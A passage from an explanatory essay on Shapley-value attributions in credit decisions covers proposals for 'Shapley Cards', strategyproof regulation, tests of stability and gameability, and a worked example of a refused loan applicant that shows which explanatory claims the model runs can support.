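Pliatsika objects that a single standard would favour consistency over relevance. Requiring everybody to use one method, including one value function, also limits them to one question. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise recommends choosing the comparison group to suit the question. For a rejected applicant, it compares the application with altered versions that would have led to a different decision, because a comparison with the whole training set can make a feature appear to have helped the applicant.

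Pliatsika's alternative is a *Shapley Card*, which accompanies the scores and states:

- why somebody requested the explanation, and whom it concerns
- which model and which outcome it explains
- the comparison group
- how the analyst grouped the features and filled in missing ones
- whether the scores are estimates, and how large the error is

A card like this shows readers which question the scores were calculated to answer, and a rival expert could repeat the calculation with another comparison group. But a company can try 50 settings and accurately fill in a card for the one it likes best. To prevent this, the company would have to register its settings before seeing the scores, or report the results for every setting that the authority considers reasonable. Caraker and colleagues offer a template for companies to disclose unstable rankings, which would help if the authority also checked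 the retraining behind the disclosure.

The two proposals are easy to combine. A regulator could require one method for each of a few common questions, such as what would have led to approval and whether the model treats men and women alike. Companies could add other analyses, each with a card, but could not substitute them for the required ones.

Economists have also looked for ways to make manipulation unprofitable. *Strategyproof Explainable AI* (Norman, 2022) considers algorithms that harm the public, for instance by helping firms keep prices high. A regulator divides the cost of the harm among the algorithms' features and taxes each firm for the features it uses. Norman shows that under certain conditions, including when the regulator uses the Shapley value, no firm or group of firms gains by misrepresenting how much a feature is worth to them. The Shapley value also has the smallest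 worst-case loss of welfare among a broad class of rules for dividing the cost.

The result shows that resistance to manipulation can depend on how people use the scores, as well as on how they calculate them. However, it assumes that the regulator knows how much harm every combination of features causes. Norman cites a demonstration by Dylan Slack and colleagues in which designers hid a feature's role from SHAP by building extra code around the model. A regulator fooled this way would not know the harm and would base the tax on the wrong figures.

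### What makes a convention good enough?

Stability is the easiest quality to measure. The authority can repeat the calculation with different random seeds or samples and count how often the stated reasons change. Pliatsika followed a standard SHAP example for recognising handwritten digits and twice drew a random comparison group of 100 images. The pixels marked as important changed noticeably, even though the model and the digits stayed the same. A convention that let lenders draw such a sample would therefore be poor. It would be better to fix the sample or require a much larger one.

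To test whether an attribution method can be gamed, the authority could ask an expert to lower the score of a protected field such as race without changing any of the model's decisions. If the expert succeeds, companies probably can too. Choosing the convention in advance doesn't remove this risk, because a company that knows the convention can train its model with it in mind, as the fall in authors' payments in the Dartmouth experiment suggests.

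A convention can be stable and hard to game but still useless, like a rule that gives "income" as the reason for every refusal. How useful a convention is depends on what the recipient wants to do with the explanation. The 1976 legislative history emphasises what applicants can learn about their own finances. For that purpose, a comparison with people who narrowly passed seems sensible. The European consumer organisation BEUC instead argues, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that an Article 86 explanation must enable people to recognise and respond to a violation of their rights. The most useful comparison may then be with somebody identical except for sex or race.

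These qualities can also conflict. Averaging the scores of many retrained models makes a ranking more stable, but an American lender has to report the factors that its own model scored. If income ranks first in the average but the lender's model relied mainly on debt when it refused an applicant, a notice based on the average could be legally wrong. A researcher studying lending in general might reasonably prefer the average.

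### One refused loan and five claims

Suppose Ruth applies for a loan. She has a large card debt and has been in her current job for only three months. The lender's model puts her risk of default at 22%, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. An auditor reruns the model, replacing her debt, her time in the job, or both with values typical of applicants who were narrowly approved, and keeping the rest of her application the same.

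| Card debt | Time in job | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 10% | Approve |
| Ruth's | Typical | 14% | Approve |
| Typical | Ruth's | 12% | Approve |
| Ruth's | Ruth's | 22% | Refuse |

*The debt had an effect.* The runs prove this, because Ruth's debt raises the estimate from 10% to 14% even with a typical time in the job. The auditor needs access to the model version that made the decision, since a retrained one might respond differently. Proving the claim doesn't require an attribution score, and a score of zero would not have refuted it.

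*Without the debt, the lender would have approved the loan.* This is also true, provided "without" means "with a typical debt", because the estimate then falls to 12%. The same is true of her time in the job. For Ruth this is probably the most useful finding, but it describes a change to only one field. If she paid off the card with her savings, other fields might change too, and the auditor would have to run the model on the whole new application.

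The claim that the debt mattered more than the job can be true of the estimated risk, but not of the decision. The debt and the job were each necessary for the refusal, so neither mattered more to it. Debt adds more to the estimated risk than the job does, whichever comes first, so every splitting rule that treats the two fields alike ranks debt higher. A rule that gave the whole joint effect to the job would reverse the order, and a different comparison group might too. An expert who makes this claim in a dispute should say whether it concerns the decision or the risk, and name the comparison group.

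*The debt accounts for 58% of the increase in risk.* The two fields raise the estimate by 12 percentage points: 4 from the debt alone, 2 from the job alone, and 6 only when both are present. The Shapley value splits the joint 6 points equally, which gives the debt 7 of the 12 points, or 58%. Other splits give it anywhere from 33% to 83%. If a regulation had named the Shapley value and this comparison group, the auditor could certify 58% as the correct result of that rule. Without such a rule, the other side's expert could defend 40% with the same four runs. The American notice has to state only the two reasons, and Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision, so adding the percentage would not help the lender meet either duty.

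*Someone is to blame.* Suppose the card debt belongs to someone else with Ruth's name, and a credit bureau mixed up their records. Ruth's real debt is typical, so the third row of the table shows that she lost the loan because of the mistake. This is valuable evidence of causation, but the debt would have the same score if the record were accurate, so Ruth needs the bureau's files to prove the mistake. To show that the bureau was at fault, she also needs evidence that it failed to take the care it owed her, perhaps by ignoring an earlier complaint. Whether the lender should have noticed the mistake is a separate question about the lender's duties.

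Ruth might instead complain of discrimination. If she had just returned to work after having children, a penalty for a short time in the job could disadvantage many women in her position. If the model has no field for sex, an attribution to its fields cannot give sex a score. A comparison of decisions for otherwise similar men and women would be better evidence, together with data on whether time in the job predicts repayment. A court would then have to decide whether the law allows the lender to use time in the job.

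She might also blame a company that sold the lender its training data, arguing that the records caused the model to penalise new employees. Her four runs do not test this, because they change her application but not the model. An expert would have to retrain the model without those records. If the penalty disappeared, the records would be a cause of it, but the seller might still have supplied accurate data under a valid contract, and the lender chose to use it.
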